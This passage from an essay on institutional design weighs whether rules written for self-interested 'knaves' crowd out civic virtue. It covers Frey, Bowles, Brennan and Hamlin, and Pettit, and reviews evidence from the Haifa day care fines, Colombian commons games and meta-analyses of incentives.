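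They also separate the two kinds of loss in Irlenbusch and Ruchala's experiment with German students. Each extra unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31, but would have raised them by 0.42 if motives had been separable. Extending this trend back to a bonus near zero gives a contribution of 34.6, about 2.5 less than the students gave with no bonus. The estimate of this second loss is less secure, because nobody observed a bonus that small and the trend is estimated from only two bonus levels.

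### What would replace rules for knaves

Frey wants to give citizens more power over decisions. In a referendum they can reverse what the legislature has decided, and with an initiative they can force a vote on a law their representatives don't want. He argues that citizens who share in making the rules have less reason to feel controlled by them. Frey and colleagues cite Swiss tax records as evidence, since taxpayers concealed less income in cantons with more direct democracy.

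Kogelmann objects that Frey recommends referendums and initiatives instead of second chambers, separated powers and the other usual checks. If referendums and initiatives were the only constraints, legislators would have wide discretion. Voters can overturn an unpopular tax law, but they may never hear about a contract that a minister steers to a friend, and they can't hold a referendum on everything a legislature does.

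Frey could partly answer this objection by keeping the other checks, since he also wants to deter exploitation. Switzerland itself combines referendums with a two-chamber parliament. But the more checks he keeps, the more his constitution resembles one written for knaves.

His own theory raises another difficulty for his proposal. Referendums show trust in citizens by letting them overrule politicians, but he wants the constitution to show trust in politicians too. Legislators might well feel controlled if voters can undo their work at any time. If control weakens civic virtue, referendums could strengthen it among voters while weakening it among the politicians they elect.

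Bowles would keep incentives but change the message people take from them. He and Polanía-Reyes find the idea in Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that a punishment could also be "a moral lesson" if it marked the offence as shameful. Their main modern example is Ireland's small tax on plastic grocery bags, introduced in 2002 after a large publicity campaign. Bag use fell by 94 percent within two weeks. They contrast the tax with the fine that day care centres in Haifa charged for late pick-ups. The centres gave no justification for the fine, and it increased lateness.

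The comparison can't show that the moral message made the difference. Shoppers choose a bag deliberately and in public, while parents may be late because of traffic, and few other people notice. Shoppers can also easily avoid the bag tax by bringing a bag from home, which would appeal to a knave as much as to anyone.

Patricia Funk's study of voting in Switzerland provides better evidence that a fine can work as a message. Turnout fell significantly when the authorities abolished a negligible fine for not voting. Postal voting saved people effort worth much more than the fine, but had no effect on turnout. Voters apparently cared less about the money or effort than about what the fine implied about their duty.

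Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore advise making clear how a fine or subsidy serves the public, so that people endorse its purpose and don't feel exploited. It helps if whoever imposes it has nothing to gain. Bowles would also reduce the economic and political inequalities that make people suspicious of those who set the incentives. A limit on gifts to legislators could follow this advice if the legislators adopted it themselves and explained publicly what it was meant to protect.

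A fine with a moral message has an advantage over Frey's proposal, because a knave who ignores the message still has to pay. The drawback is that nobody can be sure what message people will receive. Iris Bohnet and colleagues gave investors in a trust game the option of punishing partners who betrayed them. The option made Saudi investors more likely to trust their partners and American investors less likely. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes admit that the evidence gives planners too little guidance to predict such reactions.

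### Do good motives matter if conduct stays the same?

Frey and Bowles worry mostly about what people will do once they lose their good motives. Atiq (2014) argues in *Why Motives Matter* that losing those motives can be bad in itself, even if people behave as well as before, or better.

He starts from people's preferences about their own motives. Most people want to help others and also want to be the kind of person who wants to. They would recoil from a life without kindness or a sense of duty, even if fear of punishment made them act the same way. Incentives can change people's motives so gradually that they don't notice, and they may end up with characters they would never have chosen.

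Atiq's other argument is that respect and good will between people in general depend on motives, much as friendship does. Suppose a friend who used to enjoy your company now visits only because you are useful to his career. He may visit as often as before and be just as helpful, but he is no longer your friend, because the friendship consisted partly of his reasons for coming.

Atiq therefore favours open standards over precise rules where good character matters. A driver told only to avoid unreasonable speed has to think about what is safe for other people, while one given a limit of sixty miles an hour only has to watch the speedometer. Someone designing rules for knaves would choose the precise limit, because a knave can keep disputing what is reasonable. Atiq's evidence that standards protect motives is also indirect. He relies on an experiment in which uncertain penalties caused less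 crowding out than certain penalties did, and he interprets it differently from the researchers who ran it.

A follower of Machiavelli would reply that laws exist to govern conduct. Bowles also traces this view to Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* described a hive that flourished on greed and collapsed when the bees became virtuous. A family in a burning house needs skilled firefighters who arrive quickly. If a bonus gets them there a minute sooner, it would be strange to refuse it to protect their character.

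Atiq concedes most of this. He says that someone could accept his whole argument and still insist on incentives because they do so much good. He also thinks that crowding out sometimes improves people's motives. A rich man who gives to the poor out of pity may look down on them. If he learns from a tax law that he owes them support as fellow citizens, a better motive replaces his charitable one.

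The firefighter example shows that motives can't outweigh serious harm to other people, but it doesn't show that motives are irrelevant. The friendship example is hard to dismiss, although it is more persuasive about friends than about taxpayers, who don't need the tax office to care about them. If two rules produce the same conduct at the same cost, Atiq gives a reason to choose the one that leaves good motives intact, and a follower of Machiavelli has no reason to choose the other.

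## The case for economizing on virtue without presuming its absence

Atiq would protect good motives because they are worth having in themselves. In the 1950s the British economist Dennis Robertson argued for handling them carefully because they are scarce. He said that economists economize on love, "that scarce resource". Preachers urge people to put duty before self-interest, and Robertson thought economists could help keep that task manageable. They should object to policies that needlessly set people's interests against their duty, and approve of policies that don't.

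Economizing on virtue differs from the knave principle in assuming that people have some virtue, though both favour institutions that work without much of it. People economize only on things they have. A family that economizes on butter, for example, has some and must decide what to use it for. Brennan, who had by then moved away from the position he once defended with Buchanan, remarked that a thing needn't be infinitely scarce to be worth economizing on.

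The economists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin worked out the idea of economizing on virtue at length in *Democratic Devices and Desires* (2000). They treat people as rational but also somewhat moral, and as differing in how moral they are. Their chapter *Economising on virtue* traces the idea back at least to Augustine, who discussed private property as a guard against sin.

### Using less virtue, or putting it somewhere better

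Brennan and Hamlin distinguish economizing on virtue in use from economizing on it in allocation. A town economizes in use when it replaces its parking attendants' cash bags with ticket machines, because it then needs less honesty from the attendants. It economizes in allocation when it moves its most scrupulous clerk from the parking office to the desk that awards building contracts, where the same honesty protects more money.

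The distinction matters because the economist Albert Hirschman argued that institutions that require little virtue undermine the virtue people have. Saving virtue may not preserve it, since people who never have to be honest may get worse at it. The philosopher Adrian Walsh, in a talk at the University of Oxford, recalls that Brennan and Hamlin mocked this as the "muscle wastage" thesis. The objection has some force against ticket machines, because attendants who never handle cash get no practice in resisting the temptation to steal it, but less against moving the clerk, who gets more practice than before.

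How much this matters also depends on why people want virtue. *On Virtue Economics* (Baurmann and Brennan 2016) distinguishes virtue's intrinsic value from the value of its consequences. An institution that can work with less virtue is an improvement for someone who cares only about consequences, but someone who agrees with Atiq would also want to know what happened to the attendants.

Few people recommend relying on virtue for everything. Walsh describes Australian socialists and trade unionists who left for Paraguay in the 1890s to found a colony run on fellowship, without markets. People often cite the failure of such projects and the success of markets as reasons to prefer the institutions that need the least virtue, other things being equal. Walsh thinks accounts that leave more room for virtue can explain both equally well. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that without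 trust people would have to forgo many mutually beneficial exchanges, which suggests that even markets, which economize on virtue, still need some of it.

### A corrupt court that still works

Brennan uses a game about promises to show how much difference a moderate amount of virtue can make. One player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get nothing. If she does and he keeps his promise, each gets 2. If he breaks it, he gets 3 and she loses 1. Suppose a share *P* of the population is trustworthy and nobody can tell who they are. Her average return from trusting is then

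2*P* − (1 − *P*) = 3*P* − 1

so she trusts only if more than a third of people are trustworthy. But wherever people do trust, promise-breakers earn 3 and promise-keepers earn 2. If dispositions that pay better spread, the trustworthy share will shrink until it reaches a third and trust stops.

Brennan then adds a court, with judges drawn at random from the same population. An honest judge gives the victim the 2 she was promised and leaves the cheat with nothing. A corrupt judge decides at random and takes a cut from both sides. If the victim expects to lose 3.5 to a corrupt judge, suing is still worthwhile as long as more than 40 percent of people are trustworthy. Knowing she will sue, a would-be cheat expects less from either kind of judge than the 2 he would get by keeping his promise, so he keeps it. Nobody goes to court, honest and dishonest players earn the same, and trustworthiness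 stops eroding.

If Brennan had assumed that everyone was a knave, he would have concluded that this court was useless, because every judge would be corrupt and no victim would risk suing. If he had assumed that everyone was honest, he would have found it unnecessary. The court is useful between these extremes, where real populations may well lie. Brennan cites experiments in which a third to a half of people cooperate even though they would earn more by being selfish. The low end of that range is below the 40 percent the court needs, so it would be rash to count on the court everywhere. A right of appeal to another randomly chosen judge would help, because it limits how much a corrupt judge dares to take.

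Brennan admits two weaknesses. First, a person who keeps small promises may not resist the larger temptations open to a judge, in which case a smaller share of judges than of traders would be honest. Second, someone has to make sure that courts act only when one of the parties asks them to. The court also does not increase virtue, since honest people gain no advantage over knaves who have learned to act honestly.

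### When virtue pays

In *Mechanisms and dispositional choice*, Brennan and Hamlin (2000) ask when institutions that economize on virtue produce virtue and when they crowd it out. In their model, people choose a disposition knowing that society has one device for screening people and another for sanctioning them, and that both are error-prone.

Choosing a disposition can make sense. A person who calculates each time whether to keep a promise may do worse in life than one who simply keeps promises, as long as other people can tell the two apart and prefer to deal with the promise-keeper. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how screens and sanctions affect the choice.

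Suppose public office is worth 10 to anyone who holds it. A virtuous person has a chance *a* of getting in, and a knave has a chance *b*. Once in office, the knave can take a further *G* by abusing it, and expects a penalty of *F* for doing so. As long as abuse is worth the penalty, virtue is the better bet when

10*a* > *b*(10 + *G* − *F*)

Let *a* be 0.5, *b* be 0.2 and *G* be 10. With no penalty, virtue brings 5 on average and knavery brings 4, so the screen alone is enough to make virtue more rewarding. A penalty of 5 lowers the return to knavery to 3. If the office is powerful enough for a knave to take 20 from it, and nobody punishes him, knavery brings 6, which is more than virtue brings.

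Sanctions can also make things worse by making knaves harder to screen out. Suppose the town audits its junior staff so closely that the knaves among them behave just like everyone else. Whoever promotes people to senior posts then has less evidence of who is a knave, and a knave's chance of promotion rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Even with a penalty of 5 for abusing the senior post, knavery now brings 6, so the audits have made it the better career while preventing some petty theft. This danger differs from the ones Frey and Bowles describe because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling insulted.

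The same calculation can show their danger. Suppose the penalty of 5 leaves the screen intact but comes with checks that make office less pleasant for virtuous people by an amount *k*. A rule-writer who assumes separability in effect sets *k* to zero. Virtue now brings 0.5 × (10 − *k*), against 3 for knavery, so the checks increase virtue's lead only if *k* is below 2, and they make knavery the better choice if *k* is above 4.

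All this assumes that people can take on a character because it benefits them, which Brennan doubts. If someone becomes trustworthy for the rewards, he has the same reason to cheat once cheating brings a bigger reward. Brennan borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Broome, in which a patient always recovers two days later than he believes he will. It would be best for the patient to believe that he'll be well tomorrow, but his wish to get better is no reason to think it true. Brennan suspects that trustworthiness likewise depends on really believing that it is wrong to break promises.

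An evolutionary version avoids this difficulty. If trustworthy people do better and their disposition spreads, a population can become more trustworthy without anyone having chosen virtue for profit. But this still depends on others being able to tell trustworthy people from those who are pretending, because otherwise trustworthiness has no advantage, however it comes about.

### Who applies for the job

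Brennan notes in *Selection and the Currency of Reward* (1996), a chapter in a book edited by Robert Goodin, that economists usually judge an institution by the incentives it gives the people in it. His argument about selection concerns who joins the institution and what kind of reward attracts them.

Suppose an office pays 80 in money and also offers a sense of purpose, which is worth 40 to public-spirited people and nothing to knaves. Either type could earn 100 elsewhere. The public-spirited apply, because the office is worth 120 to them, but the knaves don't, because it is worth only 80 to them. Now suppose the government raises the salary to 105 in the hope of attracting better candidates. The public-spirited still apply, but so do the knaves. Any salary between 60 and 100 would have attracted only the public-spirited, without anyone having to examine the candidates' character.

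Nobody in this example becomes less virtuous. If conduct in the office gets worse after the pay rise, a researcher might conclude that money had crowded out public spirit, when it had only brought in different people. The remedies also differ, since a government that has attracted knaves can try to hire more carefully, but one that has crowded out its officials' public spirit has to restore it.

The example leaves out the bribes a knave could take. If he expects bribes worth 30, the office at a salary of 80 is worth 110 to him and he applies. Only a salary between 60 and 70 keeps him out while still attracting public-spirited applicants. If bribes are worth more than 40, no salary does both. Audits that reduce the expected bribes from 30 to 10 widen the range to between 60 and 90. So sanctions can help a salary screen out knaves, though they can also undermine that screening.

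Low pay also keeps out some of the people a government most wants. A public-spirited lawyer who could earn 150 in private practice won't take the job for less than 110, and a salary that high also attracts knaves. The government then has to choose between a more able group of applicants and a more honest one, unless it can find another way to tell knaves from public-spirited applicants.

A fee can sometimes separate conditional cooperators from knaves. Holdahl and Wu (2026), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, model a population in which an institution charges for entry to a special zone or sells a costly label. The right price keeps the knaves out if cooperators gain more from meeting each other than knaves gain from getting in. In their model, such a scheme can help the cooperators prevail in the long run, depending on the psychological benefit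 involved. Charging people to hold public office would be a bad idea for other reasons, but a low salary works in much the same way, because only people who value the work will accept it.

### Elections as a screen

Brennan and Hamlin think elections can also select for virtue. Roger Congleton, who reviewed their book for the Independent Institute, explains the argument by comparing voting with shopping. A shopper who refuses to buy running shoes from a sweatshop has to go without them. A voter who supports the more honest candidate gives up almost nothing, because one vote almost never decides an election. If the dishonest candidate's tax plan would save her $1,000, and the chance that her vote decides the result is one in a million, then voting for honesty costs her a tenth of a cent on average. It is therefore easier for people to act morally as voters than as shoppers, and the politicians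 they elect should on average be more virtuous than the voters themselves.

This argument leads to several recommendations that a defender of the knave principle would be unlikely to make. Voters might safely give their representatives more discretion than employers give comparable people in business, and perhaps pay them less, to attract public-spirited candidates. A constitution might also provide for an unelected supreme court whose members are chosen for their character.

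Congleton finds most of the argument reasonable but doubts that voters reliably pick the virtuous. Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton all won the presidency, though he observes that nobody considers them models of virtue. Their supporters stayed with them after their deviousness became well known because they agreed with their policies. In 1980 both main candidates seemed to have high moral character, but Jimmy Carter, whom people generally saw as more strictly guided by moral rules, lost to Ronald Reagan, who had the more appealing economic programme. Congleton also thinks moral behaviour flourishes better in markets than in politics, because a customer who is sold spoiled meat can easily find another butcher, while a voter has to choose among a handful of candidates and take each one's character and policies as a package.

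A few presidents are too small a sample to show how much voters value virtue. Carter's honesty may have won him votes, but fewer than he lost over the economy. Still, Congleton's point about packages is strong, and the argument that voting for virtue costs almost nothing has a further weakness. If it costs a tenth of a cent to vote for honesty, it costs no more to vote out of spite or party loyalty. Hume's partisans, who applaud a man for cheating on their side's behalf, can vote for him at the same cost.

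In the example about choosing a disposition, Congleton's doubt means that *a* may be no larger than *b*. If voters can't tell virtuous candidates from knaves, the two chances are equal, and knaves fare better unless the penalty for abuse cancels everything they gain from it. A rule-writer would then have to rely entirely on sanctions, as the knave principle recommends. If voters prefer a capable knave, knaves fare better even when the penalty is that large. Field evidence on who enters public office is needed to show how well real elections and salaries sort candidates.

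Brennan's court doesn't depend on reliably selecting virtuous judges. He drew the judges at random because he was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that reliable selection is impossible. Congleton's objection therefore counts against schemes for placing virtuous people in the roles where virtue is needed, but much less against schemes for managing with a modest supply of virtue. Congleton accepts that some institutions, such as the US Supreme Court, are easiest to understand as attempts to make use of virtue.

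### Why virtuous politicians still need checks

Even if elections bring better people into office, Brennan and Hamlin still recommend constraining them with divided powers, two legislative chambers, federalism and regular competitive elections, most of which a follower of Hume would also choose. According to Congleton, they recommend this because virtue may not last. Moral habits respond to reputation and approval, and someone who behaved well as a candidate may stop when good behaviour no longer brings any reward. This is most likely in an office that gives its holder wide and unrestrained freedom, so a country can't simply find its most virtuous people and give them unchecked power.

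*Economising on virtue* opens with a passage from *Federalist* 57 in which Madison takes the same view. He wrote that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good, and then take precautions for "keeping them virtuous whilst they continue to hold their public trust". In *Federalist* 51 he had said that government needs precautions because men are not angels, but in this passage he also treats them as a way to help decent rulers stay decent.

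*The division of power* (Brennan and Hamlin, 2000) distinguishes checks that divide a single power from checks that separate different powers. Two chambers that must both approve a law divide the power to legislate, while a constitution that gives lawmaking to a parliament and judging to the courts separates powers. Madison warned in *Federalist* 48 that spreading power among many people is no protection if one body holds all of it, since 173 despots "would surely be as oppressive as one".

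Under the knave principle, a second chamber is useful because one set of knaves can block another. On Brennan and Hamlin's view, it can also reduce what anyone stands to gain by becoming a knave (*G* in the example above). Regular elections give politicians a reason to look after their reputations and voters a chance to replace those who haven't.

The two positions also imply different standards for judging a constitution. In *Political mechanisms*, Brennan and Hamlin (2000) want a constitution to balance three aims: limiting the government's powers, refining public opinion and selecting the most virtuous for office, and encouraging people to take part in politics in the right spirit. They say that orthodox economics can address only the first. Suppose a disclosure rule stops much petty corruption but is so humiliating that conscientious people no longer stand for office. The rule has no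 significant drawback if everyone is a knave, but Brennan and Hamlin would have to count the lost candidates against it.

Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, also rejects self-interest as the standard assumption for constitution-writers. He separates the search for an ideal constitution from the question of what would be best for a particular country now. Someone designing a constitution to work equally well in Sweden, India and the United States has some justification for expecting little of the people who will live under it, but someone writing only for Sweden can take into account how Swedes behave. Kornhauser adds that the American Senate arose partly from bargaining, because small states and slave states both wanted a chamber in which seats did not depend on population. The existence of two chambers in a successful country is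 therefore poor evidence for any theory of why a country should have two.

Even Kogelmann, who defends constitutions for knaves, argued in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* (2015) that all the existing defences of assuming self-interest in constitutional theory fail, including one from increasing costs. His later case for such constitutions relies instead on the claim that constraints make politicians better, which brings him closer to Brennan and Hamlin than his conclusion suggests.

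### Rules for people who mostly comply

A government can choose judges, but not taxpayers, for their character. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way of economizing on virtue that also covers ordinary people. In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), another chapter in Goodin's book, he argues that rational choice theory, read sympathetically, supports principles that sociologists of regulation would also find appealing.

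Pettit contrasts deviant-centred rules with complier-centred ones. A deviant-centred rule sets the reward or penalty high enough to move the most selfish person it applies to, which is far more than most people need. A complier-centred rule is designed around people who would mostly do the right thing anyway but can be corrupted.

Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance*, explains why Pettit expects deviant-centred rules to do harm. Most people reading a book in a public library never consider stealing it. A prominent penalty can make theft an option they weigh against the punishment. It also suggests that other readers have been stealing, which weakens a conditional cooperator's reason not to steal. An employee whose boss makes him watch the clock under threat of heavy penalties learns exactly when nobody is watching him. Rewards can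 have similar effects, since someone whose pay suddenly leaps may decide that he had been underpaid. Severe penalties may also discourage virtuous people from entering a field, while very high rewards attract knaves, as in Brennan's example.

These are plausible accounts of what people might be thinking, but Tena-Sánchez draws too strong a conclusion from them. He argues that people who think only of their own interests will never comply better than people with a reasonable willingness to comply, because there is nearly always some chance to cheat unseen. That is true of a nurse on a night shift, but the argument is much less convincing for an employee whose firm deducts his income tax before paying him, since he has little opportunity to cheat whatever he is thinking.

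Pettit would have rule-writers look for screens before they consider sanctions. Screens can exclude people, as when courts let the parties to a case reject jurors who have an interest in the outcome. Nobody accuses those jurors of dishonesty, and the court doesn't have to threaten the rest with punishment. Screens can also add people or options. A complaints procedure gives employees an alternative to putting up with a bad manager, and access to expert advice gives a parliament more options.

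Where screens aren't enough, Pettit would add sanctions that suit compliers. These should be moderate and should not imply that the people subject to them are wicked. If possible, they should convey a good opinion of those people and give them a chance to live up to it. He reserves severe penalties, introduced gradually, for people who keep behaving as knaves. In Boston, the commissioner might have started with a roster that made Monday absences easier to cover, then spoken privately to firefighters who were often ill on Mondays, and docked pay only for those whose absences continued.

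Kogelmann complains that Pettit gives no clear example of how this escalation would work. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, on whom Pettit draws, give one for business regulation. In their enforcement pyramid, a regulator first tries to persuade a firm to comply, and moves to a harsher measure only after exhausting the milder ones. They call the drastic step at the top, such as revoking the firm's licence, the "benign big gun". Starting with persuasion may also reduce resistance from firms. Tena-Sánchez cites Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who found that regulators who rely mainly on punishment can provoke firms into sharing loopholes and lobbying against the rules, to which the regulators respond with more rules.

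The pyramid meets Kogelmann's objection for firms but not for legislatures. A factory inspector has authority over the factory, can return next month, and gains nothing by closing it. But the people best placed to escalate against a government are often its political opponents, who have a motive to start with the harshest penalties. A gentle first step also does little to stop a minister who plans one enormous theft before retiring. If the worst officials do a disproportionate share of the harm, that first offence could do more harm than all the resentment Pettit hopes to avoid.

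Julian Le Grand, a scholar of British social policy, offers a way to avoid escalation. He recommends incentives that appeal to both knaves and public-spirited people, whom he calls knights, so that nobody has to find out which is which. Under a British scheme of the 1990s, family doctors could keep what they saved from their budgets as long as they spent it on their practices. A knight could use the money to treat patients better, and a knave could use it to make the building nicer to work in. It is harder to think of a similar incentive for a minister awarding a contract, because a knave wants his friend to get it.

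## Do fines and payments reduce willing cooperation?

Pettit and Le Grand go to some trouble to spare decent people a plain fine or payment. This is worthwhile only if fines and payments reduce willing cooperation by enough to matter. A defender of the knave principle can accept a small loss, but Frey's case for a trusting constitution depends on a fairly large one. The example that writers on this subject use most often comes from a group of day care centres in Israel.

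### The Haifa day care centres

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. The parents' contract did not cover lateness. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random posted a notice that anyone more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. Twelve weeks later the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

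| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the six centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high. It hardly changed at the other four, so the season or the traffic is unlikely to explain the increase. The six centres had about 34 children each, so late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 percent of the total to 10 percent, and most parents still arrived on time.

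Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a purchase. Parents had felt they shouldn't abuse a teacher's kindness, but they saw nothing wrong with buying extra care at 10 shekels a time. This explains why more parents came late once the fine was introduced. It explains less easily why they kept coming late after the fine ended, since the teachers were then doing them a favour again. To account for that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

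Their other explanation doesn't depend on moral motives. Before the fine, parents didn't know how a manager might respond to repeated lateness. She might even expel the child. When she announced a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that this was the worst she would do, and they remembered it after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which all parents are rational and selfish. The model predicts little lateness at first, more with the fine, and no improvement after the fine is removed. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, which also fits, because parents would test the manager's patience gradually. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

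The daycare fine, the most famous case of crowding out, may therefore not be an example of it. If parents only learned from the fine how mild the manager was, they could have been knaves all along. The fine would then have failed because it replaced the vague threat of a serious penalty with a definite but trivial one, and a follower of Hume would respond by setting a higher fine.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over eighteen weeks, this time keeping records for each family. Lateness again rose with the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. This fits poorly with the idea that the fine destroyed a sense of obligation, because a fine can do that only to parents who have one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments that measured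 people's moral motives separately and found more crowding out where those motives were stronger. The families in Haifa behaved more like selfish parents who discover that lateness is cheap, since among such parents those who gain most from being late would respond most. But a parent with a long commute can be both conscientious and often late, so the family records are consistent with either explanation.

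For the second study, the managers agreed to let the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein telephone them and check. In *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, Rubinstein (2005) cites the first study when he complains that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* reproduces the passage. The summary he was answering describes a fine for each minute of lateness. Parents actually paid the same for eleven minutes as for an hour, so the fine was a much weaker test of whether penalties deter.

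A later attempt by other researchers did not reproduce the Haifa result. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it ended. Metcalf and colleagues also saw no sign that the fine changed how people judged lateness morally. They point out that a survey is not a field experiment. The difference matters here because people who imagine a fine may just report what they think fines do, and the Haifa result attracted attention because most people would not have predicted it.

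### A nuclear waste site and a shared forest

The other classic case is a 1993 survey in which Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked about 300 people living near a proposed nuclear waste site in Switzerland whether they would accept it. About 51 percent said they would. The researchers then asked the same people to suppose that the government would pay every resident a few thousand dollars a year. Acceptance fell to about 25 percent, and larger payments did not raise it.

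This survey concerns civic virtue more directly than late pick-ups do, because the residents were considering a burden they would bear for the whole country. But their answers didn't commit them to anything, so if an online survey is weak evidence that fines deter, this one is also weak evidence that payments backfire. Residents may also have taken the large payment as a sign of danger, or turned down the first offer in the hope of a better one. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who reported the survey in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), examined both possibilities and thought neither explained the fall.

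*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) describes an experiment by Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues with 112 villagers in rural Colombia whose livelihoods depended on the forest. Playing for real money, each villager chose privately how many months to spend taking from an imaginary shared forest. Each earned more by taking more, but the group did best if everyone held back. For eight rounds the villagers played without talking and without any rule. On average they spent about three months less taking from the forest than would have earned them the most individually, roughly halfway between that amount and what was best for the group.

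The experimenters then let some groups talk between rounds, though nobody could make a binding promise. These villagers held back by four months or more. Other groups could not talk but faced a regulation. The experimenters announced the level that was best for the group, inspected players occasionally and fined those who had taken more, although the expected fine was too low to make full compliance the most profitable choice. At first these villagers kept close to the announced level. By the last three rounds they were choosing almost as selfish players would, and they gave up only a fifth as much income for the forest as the villagers who could talk.

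Bowles concludes that the fine "all but extinguished" the villagers' ethical motives. They did show less restraint than before the regulation. But restraint here means the gap between what villagers took and what a purely selfish person would take, and the fine had lowered the selfish amount, so the forest suffered less than the loss of restraint suggests. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that the fines failed to reduce overuse in the longer run, not that they increased it. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the fine insulted the villagers. People who resent being treated as thieves should resent it at once, yet the villagers obeyed for two rounds and then complied less and less. They may have been learning how rarely the inspector came, or noticing that others were cheating.

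Cardenas later ran a similar game, mentioned above as a case of crowding in, in which a small fine increased villagers' restraint. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, less than 6 percent of what it would have had on selfish players. He took this to mean that the fine worked as a signal, reminding villagers that the resource belonged to everyone. It isn't obvious why a fine would remind people of their duty in this experiment but release them from it in the earlier one, since the experimenters announced the level that was best for the group in both.

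A third Colombian experiment suggests that fines can help by reassuring people. Among 128 villagers in five communities, cooperation stayed high as long as a fine was in force, whether the fine was large or small. Groups that rejected a fine began well, but their cooperation slowly broke down. Conditional cooperators who see others cheating can retaliate only by ceasing to cooperate themselves. Even a small fine can make this retaliation unnecessary.

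### Fifty experiments

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected every economic experiment they could find that allowed a test of separability. The fifty studies cover more than 26,000 people from 36 countries. They call the two kinds of loss in their expression categorical (*c*) and marginal (*m*). They call crowding out strong when behaviour is worse with the incentive than without it.

Crowding in appeared in 31 percent of the studies. Among the likely mechanisms for crowding out, moral disengagement may be at work in 49 percent of the studies, bad news in 29 percent, loss of autonomy in 25 percent and changed learning in 18 percent. Some studies fit more than one mechanism.

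The proportion of studies that found crowding out, two in three, is not a reliable estimate of how often fines reduce public spirit. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that the experimenters mostly chose games about sharing and contributing, in which people have a moral motive to lose. The results may carry over to blood donation, but they have little bearing on how an incentive affects someone cleaning hotel rooms. Some cases of both crowding in and crowding out also involved nothing like a fine. One case of crowding in compared workers who kept the same employer with workers who got a new one each round, and in another, Zimbabwean villagers could criticize each other's contributions, with no money involved. In one case of crowding out, players competed for the right to go on to a second round. Studies in which a fine backfires are also easier to publish than studies in which it works as expected,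 and counting studies can't remove that bias.

The effect of payment on willing cooperation may depend partly on the size of the payment. Gneezy and Rustichini had 180 Israeli students collect donations from households. The unpaid students collected the most, followed by those on high pay and then those on low pay. Even the high pay was too low to make up for the willingness it drove out.

The effect of a fine or payment also depends on who knows about it. In an experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser, a weak penalty reduced cooperation when only the offender knew about it, but increased cooperation when the whole group was told, even though nobody learned the offender's name. Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Myers studied 217 American volunteer firefighters, some of whom received small stipends. The stipends increased turnout among volunteers who cared little about their image but made no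 significant difference among those who cared a lot, perhaps because a paid volunteer looks less generous. These volunteers are more like Boston's firefighters than day care parents are, and the stipends did not significantly reduce turnout in either group.

Incentives seem to work better when they come with a reason. Italian students contributed more to a common pot when experimenters told them they had an obligation to, and more still when a weak incentive accompanied the statement. A stronger incentive added nothing more, and it had no effect without the stated obligation. This fits Bentham's idea of a penalty as a moral lesson. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also note that crowding in is more common in games with more than three players, which resemble public policy more than two-person games do.

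The clearest support for Titmuss comes from Sweden, where Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 262 students to take the health examination required to become a blood donor. Among women, 52 percent agreed when offered no payment and 30 percent agreed when offered payment. Payment had no effect on men. Adding the option to give the money to charity eliminated the drop among women.

### Performance at a task

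Much of the evidence both sides cite is about how well people do at a task. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students fifty questions from an IQ test. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who were offered nothing extra. The tiny payment may have reduced their interest in the puzzles, but that wouldn't show that it made them worse citizens.

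The largest review of this kind in economics is Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*. They gathered 1,568 estimates from 44 studies published in economics journals. To compare school grades with blood donations and output at work, they converted each estimate into a partial correlation, using its t-statistic *t* and degrees of freedom *df*:

*t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

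Cala and colleagues measure the relationship between pay and performance as a correlation, holding each study's other factors fixed, so 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The raw average is 0.046. By one of their estimates, positive, statistically significant results are almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, and correcting for this reduces the average to about 0.02. The corrected effect in field experiments is zero or tiny in every context they examined. In the laboratory it is 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14. A correlation of 0.07 means that pay accounts for about half a percent of the variation in performance.

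An average effect near zero is disappointing for anyone who relies on payments to change how knaves behave. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that payments usually backfire, because the average would then be below zero. It is much less informative about the weaker claim that payments drive out some good will. An effect near zero could mean that money does nothing, or that it drives out about as much motivation as it adds, like the fine of exactly 5 in the earlier example. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how purely selfish people would have responded to the same payment, and few field studies can work that out.

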